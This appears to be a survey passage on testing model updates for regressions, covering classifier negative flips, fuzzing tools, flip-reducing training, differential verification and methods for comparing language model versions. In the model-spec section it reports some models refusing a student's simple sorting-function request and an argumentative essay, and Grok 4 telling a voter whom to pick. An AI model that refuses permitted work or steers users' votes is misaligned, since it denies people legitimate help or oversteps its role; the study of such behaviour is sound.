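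The negative flip rate also depends on the kind of update. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 gave a rate of 4.9%, and doubling the number of training images per class gave 4.0%. Doubling the number of classes from 500 to 1,000 gave 8.1% on images of the original classes. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, attribute the harm from new classes to smaller margins. The margin is the correct class's raw score, before conversion to a probability, minus the highest raw score among the other classes. Adding classes leaves less room between them, which shrinks the margins. In their example, a model that has to learn dogs starts to confuse them with the cats it already knew.

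The testing program can also cause flips. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of videos, each showing a physically possible scene and an impossible one. The model passed a test if it rated the possible scene as more plausible. They ran each test under four settings for how much of the video the model used and took the majority result, counting a 2–2 split as inconclusive.

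Huo and colleagues then changed how the testing program computed scores, without changing the model. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% even though the number of tests passed fell from 228 to 226, because more tests ended in a tie and dropped out of the total, which shrank from 470 to 442. A release check based only on accuracy would have approved the change. But 114 tests passed in fewer of the four settings than before, while 100 passed in more. In 43 of the 114, the majority result stayed the same, so a check for ordinary negative flips would have missed them.

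Systems other than classifiers have the same problem. A new version of a retriever, the part of a search system that selects documents, can do better on average but worse on some queries. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures these losses.

### Why two versions can be hard to tell apart

If developers retrain a model from scratch, an ordinary labelled test set will reveal plenty of negative flips. Flips are harder to find when the new version is a slightly altered copy of the old one, because the two decision boundaries nearly coincide. Developers often make such copies when they compress a network to run on a phone, for example by pruning it or by quantisation, which stores its numbers with fewer bits.

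Suppose compression changes each class's raw score by at most 0.01. The top class can lose at most 0.01 and any other class can gain at most 0.01, so the prediction can't change if the top class leads by more than 0.02. The original and compressed models can therefore disagree only on inputs where the original's top two scores are within 0.02 of each other, and few real images meet that condition.

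In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and internal values to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. A tester can therefore be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of similar images, but the test doesn't show where those disagreements are.

DeepXplore's search works poorly on such pairs, as it did on nearly identical digit classifiers. When the models are almost the same, so are their gradients, and with equal weights the two opposing parts of the search's objective nearly cancel, leaving little gradient to follow.

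### DiffChaser: looking where the model is undecided

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) makes use of the thin strip. Instead of trying to push the versions apart, it looks for inputs on which one version can barely choose between two classes, and checks whether the other version chooses differently. The search is a genetic algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 copies of a seed image and add random noise to each, within a limit on how far any pixel may change.
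2. Run both versions on the copies. If they disagree on one, save it and stop.
3. Otherwise, score each copy by the gap between the two highest raw scores. A smaller gap is better.
4. Keep the best copy. Replace the others by mixing the pixels of pairs of good copies and changing some pixels at random, then return to step 2.

The search needs raw scores but not weights. If both versions return scores, the search moves half of the copies toward one version's boundary and half toward the other's. If the phone version returns only its answers, the original's scores can guide the whole search because the two boundaries are close together.

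Xie and colleagues also tried steering the search towards points where three or more classes are nearly tied. On two small LeNet digit classifiers, the two-class rule found more than twice as many distinct inputs on which the models disagreed, but the mistakes were less varied. On ResNet-20, which classifies CIFAR-10 images, the choice of rule made little difference.

The DiffChaser paper compared its tool with DeepXplore and TensorFuzz on 100 seeds per model, allowing two minutes for each seed. To vary the difficulty, it reduced the precision of either a random 1% of the weights or all of them from 32 to 16 bits. The table gives the share of seeds from which each tool found a disagreement.

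| Model | Weights cut to 16 bits | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 | All | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | All | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| ResNet-20 | All | 100% | 21% | 40% |

DiffChaser's success rate measures how often its search succeeds, not how often users will notice a difference, so a rate of 100% doesn't mean that compression ruined the model. The search looks for inputs on which the original model is close to a tie, where chance largely determines which version changes its answer. If the original changes its answer and the compressed copy doesn't, the disagreement is a positive flip, provided the seed's label still holds.

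The tool is more informative about the software that converts models for phones. Xie and colleagues converted the three networks with TensorFlow Lite, for Android, and CoreML, for Apple devices, and let DiffChaser search for up to three minutes per seed. It found disagreements for 4 to 18% of the seeds with TensorFlow Lite and 85 to 100% with CoreML, although these conversions used no quantisation and should have left the models' behaviour unchanged. Xie and colleagues suggest that the platforms may handle decimal numbers differently. Adding 16-bit quantisation in CoreML didn't raise the success rate for any network, so a developer who saw only the quantised results could easily have blamed quantisation instead of the conversion itself.

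Searching near ties suits compressed copies better than retrained models. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained several copies of ResNet-18 to tell Labradors from French bulldogs and plotted the scores for each test image. Some negative flips were close to the old model's boundary, but others were on images that the old model had classified by a wide margin, because retraining had moved their scores far enough to cross the boundary. A search that rewards small gaps would steer away from those images, even though errors on them would surprise users most.

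### TensorFuzz: looking for unfamiliar activity

TensorFuzz adapts coverage-guided fuzzing, a method for testing ordinary programs, to neural networks. A coverage-guided fuzzer randomly changes inputs and keeps any input that runs code no earlier input ran, so that later changes can build on it.

TensorFuzz measures coverage using a network's internal values, because code coverage is not a useful guide for testing networks. For each new input, it records a list of these values, often just the raw scores or the layer before them, and finds the most similar list among the inputs it has kept. If the distance between the two lists exceeds a set threshold, the new input counts as new coverage and joins the collection. When choosing which input to alter next, TensorFuzz favours recent additions.

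To compare the 32-bit and 16-bit digit classifiers, Odena and Goodfellow added noise to seed images but kept every pixel within 0.4 of its original value, so that nearly every digit would stay recognisable. TensorFuzz found disagreements for about 70% of the seeds. A random search with the same number of alterations found none, which suggests that keeping unfamiliar inputs helps.

This is far better than the 0 to 2% that Xie and colleagues report for TensorFuzz on their digit classifiers. They used different networks, stopped after two minutes per seed and had to modify TensorFuzz to run it on their models, so the results aren't directly comparable. TensorFuzz is also at a disadvantage in this task because its coverage measure counts any unfamiliar activity in one network, and most such activity occurs far from the strip where two versions differ.

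### DRFuzz: looking only for losses

DiffChaser and TensorFuzz save any input on which the models disagree. *Regression Fuzzing for Deep Learning Systems* (You et al., 2023) introduced DRFuzz, which looks specifically for negative flips, inputs that the old version classifies correctly and the new one doesn't. It starts from labelled images and alters them in ways that should leave the label valid, such as changing the contrast or rotating them slightly. As long as the alteration hasn't changed what the picture shows, the original label determines which version is wrong, so nobody has to judge each disagreement by hand.

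Three parts of the search work together:

- **Choosing alterations.** DRFuzz doesn't pick every alteration equally often. It favours those that have been productive so far, while still giving the others a chance.
- **Rewarding diversity.** The search aims for as many different faulty behaviours as possible. If the new version already reads one altered 7 as a 1, a hundred more images showing the same error add little, while an image that it reads as a 2 reveals something new.
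- **Screening.** Repeated alterations can turn a digit into a smear. DRFuzz uses the discriminator of a generative adversarial network to filter out images that look unrealistic.

You and colleagues tested four kinds of update: further training on additional data, adversarial training, repairing a model's known faults, and pruning. Pruning is close to DiffChaser's original use, but the other three are meant to improve the model, so anything they break is easier to overlook.

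On average over these tests, DRFuzz found about 12.8 times as many regression faults as DiffChaser (1,177% more) and 6.4 times as many as DeepHunter, another coverage-guided fuzzer (539% more). A few cases in which the older tool found almost nothing can dominate an average of percentage gains, so these figures call for some caution. Counting only negative flips also puts DiffChaser at a disadvantage, because it was built to find disagreements of either kind between near-copies.

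Aghababaeyan and colleagues object that DRFuzz and DiffChaser can produce only altered versions of existing images. Their own tool, DiffGAN, generates new images, but these have no labels, so someone must label each one before the tester knows whether the update made the classifier better or worse on it. DRFuzz's screening step may discard images that a person would find clear, just as the automatic validators rejected readable digits on grey backgrounds.

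### Training a new version to keep what worked

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. The obvious way is distillation from the old model, but the new one then copies its mistakes too. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, puts more weight on imitating the old model where it was right. It adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = Σ [α + β · r(x)] · D(x),

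where the sum runs over the training images, r(x) is 1 if the old model classified x correctly and 0 otherwise, and D(x) measures how far apart the two models' outputs are. With α = 1 and β = 5, a difference counts six times as much on an image that the old model got right.

Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet. Without the penalty, the second copy had negative flips on 6.44% of the 50,000 test images, or 3,220. Adding the penalty cut the flip rate to 2.35%, or 1,175 images, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation (β = 0) gave a flip rate of 3.90% and an error rate of 31.12%. Imitating the old model only where it was right (α = 0, β = 1) gave a flip rate of 5.25%. Too much weight (β = 20) raised the flip rate to 6.94%, which is higher than without the penalty.

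The penalty raised the error rate only slightly, but it also removed most of the gains. The share of gains equals the fall in the error rate from the old model to the new one plus the share of losses, so in this experiment gains dropped from 6.39% to 2.12% of images. The penalty removed about two-thirds of both gains and losses. It made the new model more like the old one in general, including on images the old model got wrong.

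Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this drawback by reducing the effect of randomness in training. Each class's raw score for an image varies from one training run to the next. If its standard deviation is 1, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. Averaging the scores of eight runs on each side reduces this to √(2/8) = 0.5, so far fewer scores shift enough to change the answer. Running eight networks for every input takes a lot of compute. The method, ELODI, therefore uses the eight networks only during training, to teach a single network to reproduce the average of their scores.

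The table shows updates from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 on ImageNet in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. The gains are calculated from the error rates and losses. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| Method | New model's error rate | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.7% | 4.3% | 9.9% |
| Focal distillation | 26.3% | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| ELODI | 23.1% | 2.1% | 10.0% |

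ELODI halves the losses and keeps the gains, while focal distillation gives up about three points of gains to avoid 1.4 points of losses. Focal distillation seems to give up less when compared with Yan and colleagues' own untreated ResNet-50, which had an error rate of 25.9%. ELODI's result depends on the old model having been trained in the same way, so it doesn't help developers whose current model was trained normally. For them, Zhao and colleagues add a second term that pulls the new model towards the existing one.

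ELODI's advantage is smaller when an update adds classes, the case that Ricci and colleagues address. During training, their method adds a constant to the raw score of each new class. If "cat" is an old class and "dog" a new one, the network classifies an image of a cat correctly only when its raw score for "cat" exceeds its raw score for "dog" by more than the constant, so it learns a wider margin for cats. That margin remains when the constant is removed after training. Because this makes the new classes harder to recognise, the network also learns from the old version and from a new model trained normally on all the classes.

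Ricci and colleagues tested an update of ResNet-18 from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test set has the same number of images for each class, so the error rate on the new classes follows from the overall error rate and the error rate on the original 500.

| Method | Losses on old classes | Error, old classes | Error, new classes | Error, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.2% | 28.4% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
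| Focal distillation | 8.1% | 27.7% | 37.7% | 32.7% |
| ELODI | 7.6% | 27.3% | 37.0% | 32.1% |
| Ricci and colleagues' method | 6.1% | 24.7% | 40.8% | 32.8% |

Their method causes a third fewer losses than ordinary training at almost the same overall error rate. But its error rate on the new classes is 3.4 percentage points higher, and recognising those classes was the purpose of the update. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the old classes are used for. When the update also moved to ResNet-50, the error rate on the new classes was only slightly higher (30.7% compared with 30.4%), and losses fell from 6.1% to 3.8%. ELODI had more losses in that setting, at 4.3%, but a lower overall error rate.

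Some methods leave the new model's training unchanged. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes systems that keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers, or combine them, for each input. This roughly doubles the computing needed if the models are the same size, and works only as well as the rule for choosing. The paper also describes a stricter form of training that requires the new model to stay within a maximum negative flip rate, possibly zero. In practice, its developers relaxed this requirement into a penalty much like the ones above, so it guarantees nothing about new inputs. *RAGFlip* mentions interpolating between the old and new weights as an option that needs less computing.

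### Proving how far two versions can differ

A search that finds no disagreement may have missed one. Differential verification tries to rule this out by proving that, for two networks f and f′, |f(x) − f′(x)| < ε for every input x in a given region.

Consider a network with one input x, two neurons and one output. Both neurons use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

first neuron = ReLU(1.94x), second neuron = ReLU(1.02x), output = first − second.

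A compressed copy rounds the weights to 1.9 and 1.0. We want to know how much the outputs can differ when x is between 0 and 1. The table gives the range of each quantity.

| | Original | Copy | Copy minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0 to 1.94 | 0 to 1.90 | −0.04 to 0 |
| Second neuron | 0 to 1.02 | 0 to 1.00 | −0.02 to 0 |
| Output | −1.02 to 1.94 | −1.00 to 1.90 | −0.04 to 0.02 |

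A verifier that analyses each network separately can use only the first two columns. It cannot rule out that the copy outputs −1.00 while the original outputs 1.94, so it can prove only that the difference is at most 2.94. *ReluDiff* (2020) instead pairs each neuron with its counterpart and tracks the difference between them from layer to layer, as in the last column, which gives a bound of 0.04. A bound on the size of a difference still holds after ReLU, because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers.

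The true maximum is 0.02, since the outputs are 0.92x and 0.90x. The bound is too high because the intervals treat the two neurons' differences as unrelated, although both depend on the same x. Splitting the input range into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and analysing each half separately lowers the bound to 0.03, and further splits bring it closer to 0.02. When a network has many inputs, there are many possible splits, so ReluDiff uses the difference between the two networks' gradients to choose which input's range to split.

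A verifier can also keep the formulas −0.04x and −0.02x instead of turning them into intervals. Subtracting them gives −0.02x, and the bound is exact. ReluDiff discards such formulas at some of its ReLU steps, which loosens its bounds. *NeuroDiff* (2020) replaces them with approximations that still depend on the inputs, which preserves more of the connection between neurons.

The advantage over separate analysis is clearest when both networks are identical. Every paired difference is then zero, and ReluDiff proves equivalence in one pass. The other tools in its comparison failed to prove it.

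A bound on how much raw scores change between versions can rule out negative flips. If no class's score changes by more than ε for any input in a region, the new version gives the same answer wherever in that region the old version's leading class is more than 2ε ahead. The bound doesn't rule out flips where the lead is 2ε or less, so those inputs are a sensible place to run a search such as DiffChaser's. A proof that the versions agree doesn't show that their answers are correct, because both can make the same mistake.

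The method is much more limited than testing. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff need networks with matching layers, which excludes an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. Two separately trained copies have matching layers but unrelated weights, so the paired differences are large and the bound is of little use. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, reports that ReluDiff handles only ReLU-style networks. It also describes a related tool, DiffRNN, which extends the idea to recurrent networks, which process sequences. A proof about the weights may also miss differences that arise when two devices do the same arithmetic differently, like those DiffChaser found after conversion to CoreML.

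Size is the other obstacle. Researchers have mostly tried these tools on networks with a few hundred to a few thousand neurons, whereas ResNet-50 computes millions of internal values for one photograph. VeryDiff, which Teuber, Kern and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed for pruned networks and for guarantees that cover more than tiny neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. It checks whether the pruned copy gives the same answer wherever the original is sufficiently confident. On small networks that classify particle jets at CERN, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier. A proof may be practical for a compressed sensor model of that size, but developers still have to rely on testing for large image classifiers.

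### Deciding whether to release

A developer can combine these methods in a release check with four stages.

Both versions classify the same fixed set of labelled images from real use, with the same testing program. The developer records accuracy as well as the gains and losses for each class. The total includes every image, even if a version gives no answer for it, which avoids the shrinking denominator in Huo and colleagues' example. If the testing program has changed, the developer has to rerun the old version.

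To find more images that only the new version gets wrong, the developer starts the search from images that the old version gets right. DRFuzz suits most updates, and DiffChaser suits compressed copies. The developer also retests the inputs that exposed failures before earlier releases, since an update can bring an old fault back.

People check a sample of the search results for invalid and ambiguous images, then group the real losses by cause. The number of results depends on how the search was run, so it shouldn't count towards a release limit. If the new version seems to fail on snow-covered signs, the developer collects ordinary photographs of such signs and measures how often it fails on them.

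The developer should set a separate limit for each severity of loss, meaning an input that the old version classified correctly and the new one does not. A single limit would treat a confusion between two parking signs like a missed stop sign. The developer should set the limits before seeing the results, because people are tempted to excuse losses in a model that is more accurate overall.

Suppose the 10,000 images at the start of this section show road signs. The 300 losses might divide as follows.

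| Severity | Example | Limit | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Stop sign read as a speed limit | 0 | 4 |
| Moderate | Speed limit read as a different speed limit | 60 | 46 |
| Minor | One parking sign read as another | 400 | 250 |

The new version is more accurate but fails the check because of four images. Even if there had been no severe losses, the strength of the evidence would depend on how many stop signs the set contained. Finding no losses among 500 stop signs shows only that the loss rate for stop signs is probably below 0.6%, so the rarest and most serious cases usually need their own test set.

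The developer could retrain with extra weight on stop signs, or use the old version's answer whenever that version reports a stop sign. The second option is quick, but it brings back any false reports of stop signs that the new version had corrected. If the developer adds the four failed images to the training data, those images can no longer be used to test whether the fault is gone, so the next test needs new photographs of stop signs.

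## Comparing language models that answer in free text

The comparisons of classifiers start by listing the inputs on which two models' answers differ. For language models that answer in free text, this list would include almost every input. If one model replies "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital and another replies "The capital is Canberra", the texts differ but the answers agree. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as the same answer before comparing the models.

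A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, but the output of models behind a commercial service can still vary slightly between runs.

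Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no single correct answer, so a difference between two models' answers doesn't prove that either model is wrong.

### Measuring a difference

Testers mostly use three kinds of measure. Each needs a control run, in which the tester compares a model with itself to see how much difference chance and the measuring method produce.

| Measure | How it works | Same-model control | What it misses |
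|---|---|---|---|
| Exact result | A program extracts the final number or option, or runs the code the model wrote | Ask each version every question several times | Tone, reasoning and anything else outside the result |
| Rubric score | A person or model places each answer on a scale with a description for each score | Score several answers from one model, and score one answer several times | Qualities that the rubric doesn't describe |
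| Judge model | Another model reads the answers and decides how they differ | Give the judge two sets of answers from one model, with the source hidden | Differences that the judge doesn't recognise |

An option that takes less compute is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between embeddings. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) did this for 32 models and 10,000 prompts, and found that models from the same family clustered together and that different families became more alike over time. The distance doesn't show which answer is better.

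The control matters even for exact results. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly on 70% of runs. If a tester runs this same model twice and treats the runs as an old and a new version, a change will appear on 42% of such questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Single runs can also hide a real change. If an update lowers the success rate on a question from 90% to 60%, a tester who runs each version once will see a loss only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4).

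In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. One pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, differed by only 2.8 percentage points in overall accuracy, but Qwen 3 did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. A change in a question's success rate counted as reliable if it was more than 1.96 times the estimated measurement error.

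For the first pair, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Cacioli also compared single answers at temperature zero. This comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change over the ten runs. It missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that did show a reliable change.

These percentages are rough, because Cacioli used the same measurement error for every question in a pair. Both versions always got the answer right, or always got it wrong, on more than half the questions. This made the estimated error so small that two extra correct answers out of ten counted as a reliable change. On a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of ten runs differ by at least two correct answers about half the time by chance. Larger changes are more convincing. Among the questions that counted as changed, the median shift was five answers out of ten for Llama and nine for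 Qwen.

### Using disagreement to test the rules

Disagreement between language models can reveal faults in the rules that their developers want them to follow. OpenAI publishes such rules in a document called the Model Spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for requests that such rules don't settle:

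1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations with users.
2. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that sets the two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.
3. The language model also wrote variants in which the user leans towards one value or the other. After removing failed attempts, Zhang and colleagues had over 410,000 scenarios.
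4. Twelve models answered each scenario: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.
5. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). An automated step then matched every real answer to a score.

The disagreement on a scenario is the larger of two standard deviations, one for the models' scores on each value. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which requires at least two models to score three or more points apart. Six models scoring 5 and six scoring 2 would just reach this threshold.

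This measure detects splits between groups of models but mostly misses a single model that differs from the rest. If eleven models score the same and the twelfth is five points away, the standard deviation is only 1.38. So Zhang and colleagues searched separately for answers that scored at least four points away from those of nine or more other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most such answers. For example, Grok 4 told an undecided voter which presidential candidate to choose. In another case, three Claude models declined to simply write a short sorting function for a student's assignment.

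More than 70,000 scenarios produced disagreement among most of the models. To find out whether flaws in the rules caused this, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each labelled every answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if a majority labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 random scenarios from each group.

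| Scenarios | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues then grouped the scenarios more finely by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. All five failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the highest disagreement and in 0.7% of those with the lowest.

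When five models all fail with similar answers, they may share a fault. If their answers are very different, the rules may be at fault, because a varied set of answers is more likely to include an acceptable one if the rules allow any. In some of the scenarios, no answer could satisfy every rule. For example, one rule requires the model to assume that the user has good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. If a request could be legitimate research or could cause harm, helping breaks the restrictions and refusing breaks the rule about good intentions.

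Vague rules can also cause the disagreement. All five models learned to follow the same document, but if it doesn't settle a case, training may teach them to handle that case differently.

The figures don't prove that the rules are at fault in every such case. A difficult request may make models disagree and make each more likely to fail, which would raise the number of cases where all five fail even if the rules were clear. The 9.7% also includes answers that the judges found ambiguous, so it isn't a rate of definite violations. In the other 90% of high-disagreement cases, at least one model passed. High disagreement is therefore best used to choose which scenarios the rule writers should read.

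The judges are another source of uncertainty. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8% of answers, with an average of about 72%. Because judges marked about 40% of answers as failing, they would have agreed 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time by chance. Their agreement above chance was (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the high-disagreement cases instead of 9.7%.

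Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the judges' disagreements to different readings of the rules. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. o3 found no false statement in it, but Claude 4 Sonnet thought the omissions broke the rule on factual accuracy. A majority vote doesn't settle such questions, especially as language models' errors tend to be correlated. The judge o3 was also one of the five models being compared.

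The study used one answer from each model, so some of the disagreement may come from chance. Repeating a sample of the scenarios with the same model would show how much.

Comparing the models also missed some conflicts with the rules because the models responded alike. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges considered this a breach of the rule that models should present any point of view on request, although the Model Spec also calls for factual accuracy.

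### When an update breaks a prompt

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes prompts (instructions) that work well with one version. When the provider withdraws that version, the company has to move to another. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how this affected their company, Tursio, whose product turns business questions into database queries.

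Tursio's prompts passed all of Tursio's tests with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less about what the user wanted. For instance, it no longer sorted the results by date when asked how something had changed "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that Tursio's software couldn't read.

Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and more examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. They had adjusted the prompts to fix failures in these same tests, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the prompts handle new questions. For future updates, they put together 110 questions based on customers' real use.

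The same update can improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model gives the grade directly. With the other, EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers each question on a list that a good passage should answer, and the grade is calculated from these ratings. Human assessors had already graded the passages.

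The table shows the effect of replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini. Accuracy is the share of grades that exactly match the human grades on collections from 2019 and 2020. The losses are negative flips, as with classifiers.

| Prompt | Old accuracy (2019, 2020) | New accuracy (2019, 2020) | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 55.8%, 60.3% | 35.6%, 38.7% | 28.0% |
| EXAM | 39.0%, 50.4% | 45.1%, 51.4% | 11.5% |

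Yu and colleagues describe the losses as shares of the grades that the old version got right, but the numbers only make sense as shares of all grades. For example, they report losses of 6.7% for moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with UMBRELA and 21.8% for moving back. The 15.1-point difference matches the gap in overall accuracy between the two versions, as it should if both rates are shares of the same total. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got wrong roughly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right with UMBRELA, and about a quarter with EXAM.

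EXAM wasn't always the more stable prompt. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash caused losses of 4.8% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. A developer therefore has to test an update with the prompt the product uses.

Yu and colleagues ran all the models at temperature zero and repeated part of the experiment three times with each Gemini Flash version. Overall accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. This rules out chance as an explanation for large changes in Gemini's accuracy, but it's a weaker control for losses, because individual grades can change in both directions and leave the total the same. The repeated runs also didn't include the GPT models, which had the largest losses in the table.

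### Predicting which answers an update will break

If developers could predict which answers an update would break, they could send those requests to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several possible warning signs on six pairs of models with publicly available weights. Five pairs were ordinary updates between models of similar size, such as Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5. The sixth, Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much bigger change, so they analysed it separately. The tasks comprised two sets of multiple-choice questions, two of mathematics problems and two of programming exercises.

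The simplest sign is the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions. One of these, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new model finds its own answer than the old model does:

drift = average over the answer's tokens of [log p_new(token) − log p_old(token)].

If the new model gives every token a probability of 0.8 and the old one gives it 0.4, the drift is log 2, or about 0.69. A high value means the old model would have been unlikely to write this answer.

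Sheng and Lu first predicted losses from the new model's confidence alone, then checked whether adding another sign improved the prediction on questions not used for fitting. They scored each prediction by how often it ranked a randomly chosen loss above a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. Guessing would score 0.5.

No sign was best on every type of task. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Likelihood drift and a similar measure that compares the probabilities of many possible next tokens helped most often on programming and harder mathematics, where they improved the prediction for three of the five ordinary updates. Combining several signs rarely worked better than using the best one alone. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence is most informative when an answer is a single choice, while a model can confidently write a program with one wrong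 line.

These tests used only questions that the old model had answered correctly, which a developer can't identify without labels. In one multiple-choice set, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on such questions but 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions. Low confidence suggests that the new model is wrong, but the old model may have been wrong too. The score for likelihood drift sometimes fell less. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it fell from 0.74 to 0.72 on one set of programming exercises.

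Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This fixes some losses but also loses correct answers that only the new model gives. Only one of the three examples they highlight had a clear net benefit. After an update to Gemma, it improved results on a set of 164 programming exercises by 1.8 percentage points, or about three exercises. Sheng and Lu picked the sign after seeing the results, so a developer would need to test it on new data before relying on it.

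### Describing what changed

Model diffing is the search for general descriptions of how two models' answers differ, such as "the new version gives shorter answers", because a developer can't tell what changed from a list of thousands of differing answers. The name comes from the diff tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use one language model to propose descriptions of how two versions of a model differ, and another to check them. They group prompts by topic, and for each group the first model writes a description based on about 20 pairs of answers. The second model receives the description and an answer to a new prompt, without being told which version wrote it, and scores which version the answer fits better. A description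 passes if the scores separate the two versions better than chance. Because some descriptions would pass by luck when many are checked, the researchers apply a statistical correction intended to keep false ones to about 5% of those accepted.

In one test, the researchers edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, one of them about Albania's capital. Tests with yes-or-no answers showed almost no other change. In the free-text comparison, however, the edited model often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, even when asked about entertainers.

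Another test used a model trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and opinions, none of 135 descriptions passed. This suggests that the method doesn't readily invent differences, though comparing two sets of answers from the same model would be a more direct control. On prompts that asked the model to complete factual sentences, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed, because the altered model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. A tester who used only the first set of prompts would have missed this side effect. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method can miss rare failures because it relies on typical answers.

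*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar approach with a more technical one. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. In the technical method, a separate "reader" model processes all the answers, and a network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the reader's internal activity into simpler patterns, or features. The method then identifies which features appear more often in one model's answers.

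Both methods started from answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and a judge model checked their descriptions on 500 other prompts. For each description, Kempf and colleagues measured how often it applied to a pair of answers and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the simple method's descriptions were more general. For example, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9% with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The simple method reported more tables, while the technical one reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

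Both methods also found that a model trained on risky financial advice had become harmful. The judge detected this behaviour in only 3.4% of the pairs, but always in the model trained on that advice. A single score combining the two measures could have ranked this finding below a trivial difference in style.

Neither method discovered that developers had trained another model to assume its user was a woman. Both methods examine only the models' answers, and the answers to these prompts almost never showed the assumption. Better prompts might have revealed it.

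### Looking inside the models

Some differences between models appear in their probabilities before they change the answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible next token, even in text unrelated to the behaviour that changed. In a test with hidden biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them. The method needs access to the probabilities, and someone has to interpret the groups of words it produces.

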